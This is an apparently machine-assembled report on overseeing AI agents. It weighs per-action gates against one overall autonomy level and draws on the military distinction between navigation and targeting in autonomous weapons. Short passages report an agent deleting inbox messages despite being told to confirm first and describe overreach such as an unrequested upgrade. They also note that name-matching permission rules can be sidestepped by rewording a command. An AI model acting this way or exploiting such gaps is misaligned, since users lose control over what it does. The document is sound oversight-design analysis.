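# Autonomy by Function: Should Oversight of AI Agents Follow Action Types or Overall Autonomy?

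## What an AI agent does and what it means to gate an action

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A chatbot without tools can only return text, while an agent can also search the web, change files, send email and spend money. The term has no settled definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions.

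Because an AI agent acts, someone has to decide how much it may do on its own. One approach is to set a single level of autonomy for the whole agent. Another is to put checks on particular kinds of action and leave the rest free. The debate on autonomous weapons draws a similar distinction between a machine's navigation and its critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for a conference in March, tell a colleague, Maria, what time the flight lands, and delete a hotel booking left over from an earlier plan. The agent has six things to do: search for flights, read the user's calendar, compare fares, pay, email Maria and delete the old booking.

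### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. Anthropic's guide for software developers, *How tool use works*, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs, and the model determines when to call them. A tool call is text that requests one of these operations. To find flights, for example, the model outputs the name of a search tool, a destination and a date. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search and adds the list of flights to the conversation. The model then uses the updated conversation to produce its next request.

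*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call, so a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before any reply appears.

Not every step of the trip needs a tool. Once the flights are in the conversation, the model can compare the fares by working through the text. It can also write an email to Maria, but the email stays text in the conversation until a tool sends it.

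A gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs. The obvious place for one in the loop is after the model emits a request and before any software executes it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each requested call goes through an ordered series of checks, and each check can either decide whether the call runs or pass it to the next check. A refusal need not end the task. A Claude Code user who rejects an action can attach a comment, which the software gives to the model as the reason, and the model continues. An AI travel agent that worked this way could look for a later flight if told that the six o'clock one is too early.

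A gate can stop only the calls that pass through it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the developer's application receives anything. A gate inside that application therefore cannot stop the individual searches. This hardly matters when the agent is looking up flight times, but whoever places a gate has to know which software executes the tool.

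### Whom each step affects and whether anyone can undo it

An action type is a class of agent actions with the same kind of consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, classifies tools by action type, by how sensitive the data are, and by whether the effects reach other people, money or the physical world. Data sensitivity matters because even a mild action, such as reading a calendar, may reveal a medical appointment.

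Reversibility is a separate matter. It concerns whether, and at what cost, someone can undo an action's effects.

| Step | Action type | Whom it affects | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Reading public information | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| Read the calendar | Reading private information | The user, and people named in the entries | Nothing has changed, but the agent may later pass the contents on |
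| Compare fares | None; the model works on text it already has | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| Pay for the flight | Spending | The user and the airline | Depends on the fare: a full refund, a fee, or no refund at all |
| Email Maria | Sending | Maria and the user | No, though a correction can follow |
| Delete the old booking | Deleting | The user and the hotel | Only with the hotel's help, and only while it has a room |

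Researchers disagree about some of these entries. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agent actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing in the world. Some have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. The rest, such as deleting unique data without a backup, are irreversible. Under this scheme, sending an email is compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and buying a ticket is compensable if the user can cancel it for a fee.

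In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use five classes and treat email more severely. They classify deliberately delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because deleting it does not erase what a reader has already learned.

The difference has practical consequences, because Waghmare and Sufi attach a suggested policy to each class:

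- Where an action has no effect, the agent may act freely.
- Where exact restoration is possible, it may act and then notify the user.
- For compensable actions it should ask, or draw on a budget that the user approved beforehand.
- Where recovery is hard, it should ask every time.
- It should never take an irreversible action on its own authority, though a person may explicitly authorise one.

If Maria counts as an outsider, the last of these policies applies to the note about the landing time. Under Zhai and colleagues' label, the third would apply, and the agent could send the note within a standing allowance. The stricter policy seems right for a message that contains a secret but excessive for one that contains an arrival time, which suggests that "sending" is too broad an action type to determine the policy by itself.

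Deletion can also be hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the user must be able to write that state back without anyone else's intervention, and no outside party can have seen or acted on the change. A saved confirmation of the hotel booking meets only the first condition. The user cannot restore the reservation without the hotel, and the hotel may have given the room to someone else.

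Whether an action can be reversed also depends on timing. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) began with three grades of reversibility for actions on a phone and gave them up after workshops with 12 specialists. Some messaging apps let a sender retract a message only within a couple of minutes, and an order is easier to cancel before it ships. Even a successful reversal may leave something behind, such as a notification on somebody's screen. The Lisbon flight might be free to cancel today and cost the whole fare tomorrow, so a fixed label on the payment tool will sometimes be wrong.

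Reversibility also doesn't measure harm. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action may do serious damage before someone compensates for it. For example, a refund that takes three weeks does little to help a person whose rent is due on Friday.

### Three ways to decide at the gate

In the simplest gate, the software stops, shows a person the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. It may do this before every consequential action, or only when a warning sign appears. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical signs. It also describes review after the event, which is oversight but not a gate, because the action has already run. Later review works well enough for an edit to a private file, but it comes too late for an email that Maria has already read.

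A standing rule can decide instead. A person chooses in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a type of action, and software applies that choice mechanically. The traveller might allow searches, forbid deletions and choose "ask" for payments. Yan observes that only "allow" and "never" settle anything in advance, since "ask" leaves each covered action for the person to decide when it comes up. When rules conflict, Claude Code applies prohibitions first, then "ask" rules, then permissions, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrow permission.

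Fixed rules are predictable, but they match names and text, so they can miss an action that has the same consequence under another name. In Claude Code, a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, misses the same command with an extra option between the two words. Likewise, a rule on the trip agent's email tool would not apply to a message sent to Maria in a calendar invitation. Yan's prototype addresses part of this problem. When the agent first discovers a tool, a model labels it by its consequences, and the user's rules then apply to the labels. But the labels describe what a tool can do in general, not the details of a particular call, so a €30 payment and a €3,000 payment get the same label.

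The remaining option is an automated reviewer, a model that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's proposed actions. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* is itself a Codex agent, with the narrower job of deciding whether a specific action that crosses a boundary should run. Its policy covers, among other things, sending private data to untrusted destinations and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. Such a reviewer can use context that a fixed rule would miss, for instance that the user asked for a flight to Lisbon and the payment is for one to Porto. But it adds a second judgement that can be wrong, and the user may be unable to see the reasons for it.

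### Scope limits and sandboxes

A scope limit bounds where, on what, for how long or up to what amount an agent may act. The traveller might cap the fare at €400, confine the agent to one calendar and end its access at midnight. A gate handles each action as it arises, whereas a scope limit sets a range in advance within which the agent can act without asking again. The two often work together. Waghmare and Sufi's pre-approved budget is a scope limit that replaces repeated requests for approval, and a fixed rule at the gate can enforce it by refusing any payment above the cap. A bank card with a €400 limit has the same effect without a gate on the agent's tool calls. Zhou and colleagues describe similar bounds on the agent's loop, such as a maximum number of steps, a cost ceiling and a timeout.

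A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent's software can reach, typically to certain folders and network addresses. According to *Sandbox*, OpenAI's guide for Codex users, the sandbox sets the technical boundaries, while a separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. A course at UT Austin teaches this distinction as two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Users can let Codex write to additional folders, which widens a scope limit without removing the sandbox.

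Sandboxes suit programming, where most of the work happens on one machine. If the agent deletes the wrong folder inside a sandbox, the loss stays there. Sandboxes help less with arranging a trip, because a payment takes effect at the airline and an email takes effect in Maria's inbox. The sandbox can't control those requests once it lets them out. A sandbox can also cover only some of the agent's tools. Bolin noted in January 2026 that the Codex sandbox applied only to the tool that Codex supplies for running commands, and that tools from other providers had to enforce their own guardrails.

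### Instructions and enforced rules

The user could also tell the agent not to pay for anything without asking. That instruction becomes part of the model's input, and a good model will usually follow it. But if the model requests a payment anyway, the instruction does not block it. An enforced rule is part of the software that executes the request, so it applies however the model interprets its instructions. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows. Yan opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from a real inbox.

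Agents commonly work with both written instructions and enforced limits. Codex includes a description of its sandbox, and guidance on when to request permission, in the text that the model receives. The description helps the model avoid some actions that the sandbox would block, but the protection comes from the sandbox, which operates separately from the text.

Even an enforced rule can permit more than the user wanted. If the traveller's cap is €400 and the flight costs €310, the agent can add a €60 seat upgrade without breaking any rule. An action like this, which goes beyond the task the user assigned, is called overreach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agent permissions, recommends that tools distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended.

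### One setting or separate gates

Overall autonomy is how far an agent may act alone, expressed as one level for all its actions. The traveller chooses the level once. On the cautious level, the traveller must approve every tool call, which means at least five requests for this trip, and more if the search takes several attempts. Two of the five are for steps that change nothing. On the permissive level, the agent can pay, write to Maria and delete the booking without approval, just as it can look up flights.

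In the other design, the agent can search without asking, and can read the calendar too if the user is content with that, but it needs approval to pay, send email or delete anything. The traveller now gets three requests, one each for the fare, the message and the booking, and each concerns an action that is hard or impossible to undo.

Actual products mix the two. Codex has a full-access setting that removes both the sandbox and approval requests, but it also accepts rules for particular commands. Zhou and colleagues treat autonomy as something an operator can adjust for each task and tool. Anthropic's usage study, in which a model scored individual tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and separately for autonomy, shows why a single autonomy level may fit badly. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and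 4.4. These scores are a model's estimates, but they illustrate that an agent can work very independently on a harmless task and under close direction on a riskier one.

The question for this report is whether people should oversee AI agents through checks on particular types of action or through one setting for the agent's overall autonomy. The second design, which checks types of action, protects the traveller only if the traveller reads the three requests and the software can recognise a payment or a deletion in whatever form it comes. Some harms also arise from several steps together. If an agent reads about a medical appointment in the calendar, which it is permitted to do, and then mentions it in an email to Maria, the person approving the email has to notice that it includes the appointment.

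## The military distinction between navigation and targeting

Well before anyone built AI agents, armed forces and international lawyers had to decide whether to rate a weapon's autonomy as a whole or examine each function separately. A modern weapon may automate its flight, communications and fault checks as well as the use of force. Many governments and the Red Cross came to treat selecting and attacking targets differently from a weapon's other functions. Their reasons come from the law of war and the ethics of killing, so applying the distinction to software agents requires a separate argument.

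### Why a single scale fell out of favour

One early approach ranked machines by their level of autonomy. The US Department of Defense's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems defined four levels. At level 1, a human operator makes every decision. At level 2, the machine performs some functions once an operator switches them on. At level 3, it can start actions itself within tasks that people have permitted. At level 4, it receives a goal and works out the steps, although people can still intervene in an emergency.

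The scale soon lost supporters. According to Hayir's *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), one was the Defense Science Board, which advises the department and had abandoned levels by 2012. The main objection is that one weapon's functions can have different levels of autonomy. An aircraft may take off and land by itself but depend on a person to aim and fire. It belongs near the top of the scale for flying and at the bottom for shooting, so no single number would describe it accurately.

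In 2015 Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, proposed describing autonomy along three dimensions instead of on one scale. They are the command relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine's decision-making, and the type of function it performs autonomously. Hayir examines all three and concludes that a legal definition should be based on function.

Writers on military command usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A machine with a person in the loop waits for human input before it continues. A person on the loop can intervene while the machine works, and a person out of the loop cannot. These labels work for a single task, but they fail for a whole aircraft in the same way that levels of autonomy do.

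Complexity is no easier to use as a test of autonomy. The United Kingdom reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that can understand a commander's higher-level intent, while Estonia and Finland pointed out in 2018 that no clear line separates automated from autonomous functioning. Complexity is also a poor guide to danger, since no person decides whom a landmine kills, even though its pressure plate is a very simple mechanism.

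In 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a more detailed classification of functions. Its researchers Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen studied 381 weapon systems with some autonomy and sorted their functions into five groups. Hayir then considered which groups are critical. The test was whether autonomy in a function makes a breach of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, substantially more likely.

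| Function group | What it includes | Critical, in Hayir's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Navigation, take-off, landing, following a target or a soldier | No |
| Health management | Fault detection, refuelling, self-repair | No |
| Targeting | The process that leads to an attack on a person or object | Yes |
| Intelligence | Detecting objects, making maps, assessing threats | Sometimes, when an attack depends on the information |
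| Interoperability | Working with other machines or with people | Not on its own at present, though future swarms could change that |

### Critical functions in two definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, introduced the term "critical functions" in 2014. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the purpose was to identify the kinds of automation that raise legal or ethical concerns. A Swiss delegate expressed the same idea at a UN meeting in 2018: "What matters is the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously."

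The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) defines an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in its critical functions, meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets. The ICRC chose this wide definition so that it would cover weapons already in service, from which people can learn what makes autonomy acceptable or not.

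US policy uses nearly the same verbs. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, as Sari quotes it, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

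The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) keeps the phrase "select and engage" and explains the process. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar signals. The weapon applies force when the readings fit a target profile, a general description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature and speed of one type of military vehicle. The definition does not require artificial intelligence.

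The paper also states that neither autonomous navigation nor "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined is enough to make a weapon autonomous in this sense.

### A drone that flies itself

The Kargu, a small rotor-driven attack drone from the Turkish company STM, illustrates the distinction between navigation and targeting. Hayir reports that its flight functions are fully autonomous by the maker's account, and that its software can recognise and track targets. According to STM's product description, an operator carries out the strike. The company's chief executive has said that the drone attacks only after the operator confirms, and that the operator can abort at any time. A drone that can attack only in this way flies itself but falls outside both definitions, because it cannot attack without a person's intervention.

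But an STM video also advertises an autonomous strike mode. If in that mode the drone finds and attacks a target that no person chose, both definitions cover it, even though it flies the same way. Hayir therefore classes the Kargu as an autonomous weapon, whether or not anyone has used that mode. A UN panel reported that Kargu drones hunted retreating forces in Libya in 2020, but whether anyone has used the autonomous mode is in dispute.

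Part of the evidence for that classification is weak. The video describes a drone that strikes after someone enters the target's coordinates, and Sari holds that missiles that fly to preset coordinates cannot select targets. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, is a clearer case. It searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without a person confirming the choice.

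### Reasons for singling out selection and attack

The legal reason rests on the law of war, which binds people. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and they must take precautions to reduce that harm. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks but insists that human commanders and combatants determine whether an attack is lawful. That judgement depends on circumstances, such as who is standing beside a truck when the missile arrives. Someone who activates a weapon that will select a truck an hour later must judge without knowing who will be near it.

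Refuelling and landing raise no comparable difficulty. Hayir argues that the law concerns what happens between a weapon and its target, and that mobility functions only precede it. A faulty autopilot may ruin a mission, but on this argument it will not cause a weapon to misidentify a civilian as a soldier.

The legal case also concerns who is responsible after the event. As the ICRC observed in 2016, the programmer may not know where an army will use the weapon, and the commander may lack the knowledge or intent that a war crimes conviction requires. The ICRC did not rule out all liability, since a commander who knowingly deploys a weapon with unpredictable effects may be criminally reckless, and the state remains responsible for what its forces do.

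The ethical reason is that people, not machines, should make decisions about life and death, and it would apply even if machines complied perfectly with the law. The ICRC reported "deep discomfort" among states, experts and the public with weapons that put force beyond human control. It left open how much control would be enough. It might be enough for a person to set the parameters and decide to deploy the weapon, or a person might have to exercise judgement over each attack. The discomfort is easier to understand for a weapon that targets people than for one that shoots down rockets.

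Autonomous weapons also raise a more practical problem of predictability, because the user chooses a description of a target and something else may fit it. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, this risk depends on the weapon's reliability and can grow with the complexity of its surroundings. In war the risk is greater, because an enemy will try to hack the weapon or deceive its sensors. Hayir adds that with machine learning, operators may see a system's inputs and outputs but not why one led to the other.

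This last reason does not separate targeting from navigation as clearly as the legal one does. The ICRC warned in 2016 that a highly mobile weapon encounters more varied environments, which makes its attacks harder to foresee. A weapon that plans its own route over a large area also affects which vehicles come within range of its sensors. Mobility functions matter little while a person chooses the target, but they matter a good deal once the weapon chooses it, so Hayir's claim that they have no part in the interaction with a target seems too strong.

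### Limits on task, target, area and time

Perhaps for this reason, the ICRC has never relied on function alone. Its 2016 paper looks at weapons already in service that select and attack targets, especially those that defend ships, vehicles and bases against incoming missiles, rockets and mortar rounds. The ICRC says that effective control of these weapons seems to require several kinds of limits. The weapon has a single task, fires mainly at objects and vehicles, and operates autonomously only within a certain area and for a certain time. People also have procedures for deactivating it.

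The same paper compares two extreme cases of weapons with autonomy in the same critical functions. The first is stationary and operates only briefly, performing one task against a narrow class of targets in uncluttered surroundings. A lawyer might find its effects predictable enough for a human operator to be held accountable for them. The second roams over a wide area for a long time, performing several tasks and attacking different kinds of target in a cluttered environment. The lawyer's conclusion about this weapon "may be very different".

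Degrees of autonomy still matter within the single function of targeting. The ICRC says that munitions which search widely and for long periods have "greater autonomy" than those fired into a small target area. It preferred to study the human role in targeting rather than a technical "level of autonomy", but anyone assessing a particular weapon still has to consider how much freedom it has.

Armed forces follow many of these limits in practice. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, they generally use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many cannot move, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, are the exception. Armies have used them with far fewer restrictions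 and with "unacceptable humanitarian consequences". Weapons that select and attack targets autonomously have therefore had very different results depending on the limits on their use.

Deactivation is the least certain of the safeguards. Some torpedoes wait underwater for long periods before they attack, and the ICRC notes that communicating with underwater systems is particularly difficult. Speed is another obstacle. The ICRC says that users of vehicle protection systems can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary, but Hayir argues that one such system, the Israeli-made Trophy, must react faster than people can, so supervision would defeat its purpose. An operator may be able to switch off such a system but still have no realistic chance of stopping a particular shot.

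Some participants in the debate would use the limits to narrow the definition, so that a supervised, defensive weapon would not count as autonomous. Hayir objects that this confuses what a weapon is with whether an army may lawfully use it. An anti-vehicle mine is still a mine, even though the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines does not cover it. The distinction is useful because the definition can then identify the weapons that need scrutiny, and the limits can determine which of them are acceptable and where.

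### Disputes over what counts as critical

The ICRC's short list of critical functions leaves room for evasion. Hayir complains that states increasingly accept the term but can stretch its meaning because nobody has defined it in detail. Intelligence functions are the hardest to classify. Software that assesses threats may do most of the target development, even though another component fires the weapon. Hayir would examine each such function in context and call it critical when it is integral to the engagement.

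That closes a loophole but makes the category less clear. An official can check fairly quickly whether a weapon fires without human approval. Lawyers will disagree about whether an intelligence function makes unlawful attacks "substantially" more likely, and a government that wants to keep a system out of the category will have its own lawyers to argue that it doesn't.

Russia rejected the effort more broadly. In a 2018 paper that Hayir quotes, it said that attempts to set universal parameters for critical functions "can hardly give practical results", and it doubted that anyone could devise criteria for how much human control is significant. Hayir concedes that the functional approach does not determine how much human control a critical function needs, but answers that it can work together with other approaches. The functional approach identifies which functions to examine, and the relationship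 between person and machine then affects whether a particular use is legal.

### What selecting a target involves

"Selection" is hard to define because it involves several steps. In Sari's description of a planned NATO operation, political leaders first approve the kinds of target that may be considered. Staff find candidates, study them and put them on a list. Reviewers then check whether each candidate is a lawful target and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. Commanders rank and approve the targets that remain, and before firing, the forces on the spot must confirm that what they see is the approved target. A machine could in principle perform any of these steps, and machines already help with many of them.

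No deployed weapon performs the whole sequence. With the Harpy, people choose the target category and the area, and the weapon finds individual targets in that category. Sari concludes that target selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. The useful question is how people and the machine divide the work.

Whether mines count as autonomous weapons depends on what "select" means. The ICRC counts them because a sensor triggers the force. Sari says that they select nothing, since a mine applies no discriminating criteria and does not choose between alternatives.

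Attackers have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and Sari argues that this duty applies to each particular object, not to its category. On this reading, even though rocket launchers are military objects, an attacker must still try to establish whether the object a sensor detects is a rocket launcher or a lorry. When a weapon finds its own target, the operator cannot complete this check before launch. This strengthens the case for treating target selection separately. It also creates a problem for the ICRC, because either a person must be able to check the target after launch, or the machine performs part of a duty that the ICRC reserves for people.

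Diplomats have argued over the same words for years in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the group referred to autonomy in "identification, selection or engagement". A draft of May 2025 used only "select and engage", on the understanding that selection includes identification. The word "identify" returned in December 2025, and the draft of 5 June 2026 describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by its operator.

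The choice between "or" and "and" matters as much as the choice of verbs. A weapon falls into the category under "or" if it performs any one of the three functions autonomously, whereas under "and" it must perform all three, so a government could keep it out by assigning one to a person. Some delegations fear that this would work even if the person simply approved whatever the machine proposed.

Sari regards this as a valid concern but rejects a return to "or". If a person really identifies or chooses each target, the weapon only carries out that person's decision, much as a homing missile does. Sari would instead go back to "select and engage", define "select" broadly, and ask which tasks fall to people and which to the machine. This removes the incentive to move one nominal step to a human, but it cannot establish whether the human gives that step any thought.

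The June 2026 draft tries another distinction, under which a weapon stays in the category if people determine only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if they determine "the specific target or group of targets". The difference can be small for homing missiles. A missile fired at one known radar attacks a target that a person selected. Sari notes that if its operator lets it search more widely for any radar of the same class, it begins to resemble the Harpy.

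### Systems that recommend targets

A different objection concerns decision-support systems, which analyse information and give people assessments or recommendations. Project Maven, a US programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly combines intelligence sources to suggest targets, for instance by checking whether a suspect telephone is at a certain address. Neither system applies force, so neither is an autonomous weapon under the US or the ICRC definition.

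Yet Sari acknowledges that such systems may reduce the operator's role to confirming a recommendation. The person who approves a strike on a building makes the formal decision, but software may have determined which buildings that person considered. If the approval takes a few seconds, it is hard to see why the Harpy should face special rules when these systems do not.

One reply is that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in law. States must review an autonomous weapon as a weapon, whereas a decision-support system has at least one human decision between its output and any use of force. The people who plan or decide on the attack must still verify the target, even when a computer recommends it. The ICRC's 2025 paper leaves decision-support systems out of scope and refers readers to a separate submission on military AI, but this does not mean the ICRC considers them safe.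 The paper lists the rapid spread of AI in targeting among the trends that could erode existing limits.

These replies justify separate rules for separate kinds of system, but they do not address the worry about empty approval, which applies to any rule that treats a person's formal consent as sufficient. Hayir's broader account of critical functions comes closer, since it would cover intelligence functions on which an attack depends. But how carefully people examine a machine's output is an empirical question that no list of functions can settle.

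### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Agreement on much of the vocabulary has not produced a treaty. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers were able to block one because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

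The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text weakened on the final night. At about two in the morning, it still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed.

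Opinions of the result differ sharply. According to JURIST, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended it as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Løvold, who favours a treaty, says the process leaves Russia and the United States each with a veto, and expects states serious about binding rules to pursue them elsewhere. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days after the conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council. The ICRC (2026) published her statement under a title calling for hostilities to remain within the limits of human control, whatever the weapon or technology.

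## Arguments for and against gating agents by action type

Engineers rated a machine's functions separately well before diplomats applied the idea to weapons. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. The model has four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each gets its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, an air traffic control system might collect and display radar data without human help but leave the choice of a new course to the controller. Parasuraman and his colleagues favoured roughly that profile for risky work, with high automation of the information functions and only moderate automation of decisions.

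The functions map fairly well onto an agent that reads, recommends, decides and executes. The travel agent acquires information when it searches for flights and opens the calendar, and analyses that information when it ranks the fares. It makes a decision when it picks the 10.40 to Lisbon, and carries decisions out when it pays, writes to Maria and deletes the hotel booking. A recommendation falls between analysis and decision, because an agent that recommends a single flight has already made most of the choice. A cautious traveller could choose the flight personally and leave the reading, ranking and payment to the agent.

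But Parasuraman and colleagues divided work by stage, whereas action types divide it by consequence. Paying €310, deleting a booking and saving a draft all belong to the fourth function, carrying out an action. The model supports the view that one number can't describe an agent, but it doesn't settle which actions need a check. Its predictive value is also in doubt. Jamieson and Skraaning looked back on twenty years of realistic simulator studies, in which people ran complex industrial processes with the help of automation, and concluded that models from this field had been of little use in predicting performance.

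### When a human gate pays

Asking a person takes time, and sometimes the person refuses something harmless. A human gate on a class of calls is worth having when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that a call in the class is harmful, d the chance that the gate catches a harmful call, L the loss that such a call would cause, and c the cost of a review, including wrongful denials.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one payment in 200 is wrong, that a wrong payment loses €300, and that the reviewer catches 70% of them. Each review then prevents an average loss of €1.05. A review takes 30 seconds of time worth €36 an hour, which costs 30 cents. If the reviewer also refuses one good payment in 20, and each refusal causes €2 worth of delay, that adds 10 cents. The gate therefore saves a net 65 cents per payment. A faulty flight search, by contrast, might waste ten cents of computing,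 so a 40-cent review would lose money even if every search were faulty.

The main argument for gating by action type is that a search takes about as much effort to review as a payment, but the possible loss may differ by a factor of thousands. A single setting for the whole agent has to require the same review for both.

The value of d needs particular care because reviewers miss things. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people's tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when other information contradicts it. A user who has watched the agent make 50 correct payments may barely look at the next one.

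*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyses a similar trade-off in robotics. A robot that has failed at a task can either try the repair that its diagnosis suggests or first ask a person. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, acting has an expected loss of 7.0 units and asking 5.4, so it should ask. At 80%, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even accuracy is 59%. Doubling the penalty for asking a question lowers it to 24%, and if the penalty is large enough, the robot should never ask.

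*CATWAY* (2026) adds refusal as a third option, besides executing and asking, for a robot that receives a spoken or written command. Under its penalty values, and assuming a command is either clear or unsafe, executing is better than asking only if the chance that the command is unsafe is below about 5%. Both designs estimate the risk of each case, whereas a gate on a class of actions relies on the average risk for that class. For example, most payments to a familiar airline are safer than the average payment, and a few payments are much more dangerous.

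### A thousand calls

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and eight are irreversible, which is close to the share in Anthropic's usage study. At 30 seconds per call, a person would need about 8.3 hours to review every call but only four minutes to review the irreversible ones. Thirty seconds is realistic, since *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which median decision times ranged from 16 to 39 seconds, depending on the interface.

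The saving depends on the software identifying all eight irreversible calls. If it does, and the reviewer catches 70% of harmful calls, the remaining risk equals that of 2.4 unreviewed irreversible calls. If the software misses one, the figure rises 29%, to 3.1. A miss matters more when the reviewer is better. At a 90% catch rate, it more than doubles the remaining risk, from 0.8 to 1.7.

A person reviewing all 1,000 calls would see the missed one but might overlook it because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people must approve many requests. On these figures, full review leaves less risk than the imperfect selection only if the reviewer catches more than 61% of harmful calls over those eight hours.

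Misclassification is a realistic worry. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 real tools by reversibility, and Sufi then rated a sample again, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the old ones, and 67 of the rest were stricter. This suggests that careful people with a written definition can disagree on half the tools they rate, although the sample deliberately included every tool from two of the harder classes. The disagreement is not an error rate, because nobody knows which labels are right.

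Harm can also come from the 992 calls that nobody reviews. If one irreversible call in 100 is harmful but only one reversible call in 10,000 is, there will still be slightly more harmful reversible calls than harmful irreversible ones, because reversible calls are far more common. Undoing a call may itself cause some of this harm. Waghmare and Sufi let a program edit a file, had someone else add to it, and then restored the saved copy, which erased the other person's work. Similarly, removing a database table that an agent created leaves the database looking as it did before, but also deletes any rows a colleague has since added to the table.

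Human review of all 992 calls would still make little sense. At 40 cents per review and a 70% catch rate, it would be worthwhile only if a harmful call cost more than €5,700. It would be better to reduce the review cost, c. Fixed rules, automatic backups and automated reviewers can cover a large class of unlikely harms for much less than the cost of 30 seconds of a person's time per call.

### The case for an overall level

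Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, name five levels of overall autonomy after the user's role:

- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with it.
- A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads.
- An approver steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or proposes something consequential.
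- An observer can only watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off.

Developers can set an agent's level of autonomy separately from its abilities. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unsupervised, while a much more capable one consults its user before each step. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates that cap an agent's autonomy level. Each certificate would cover a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool for changing databases would have to renew it.

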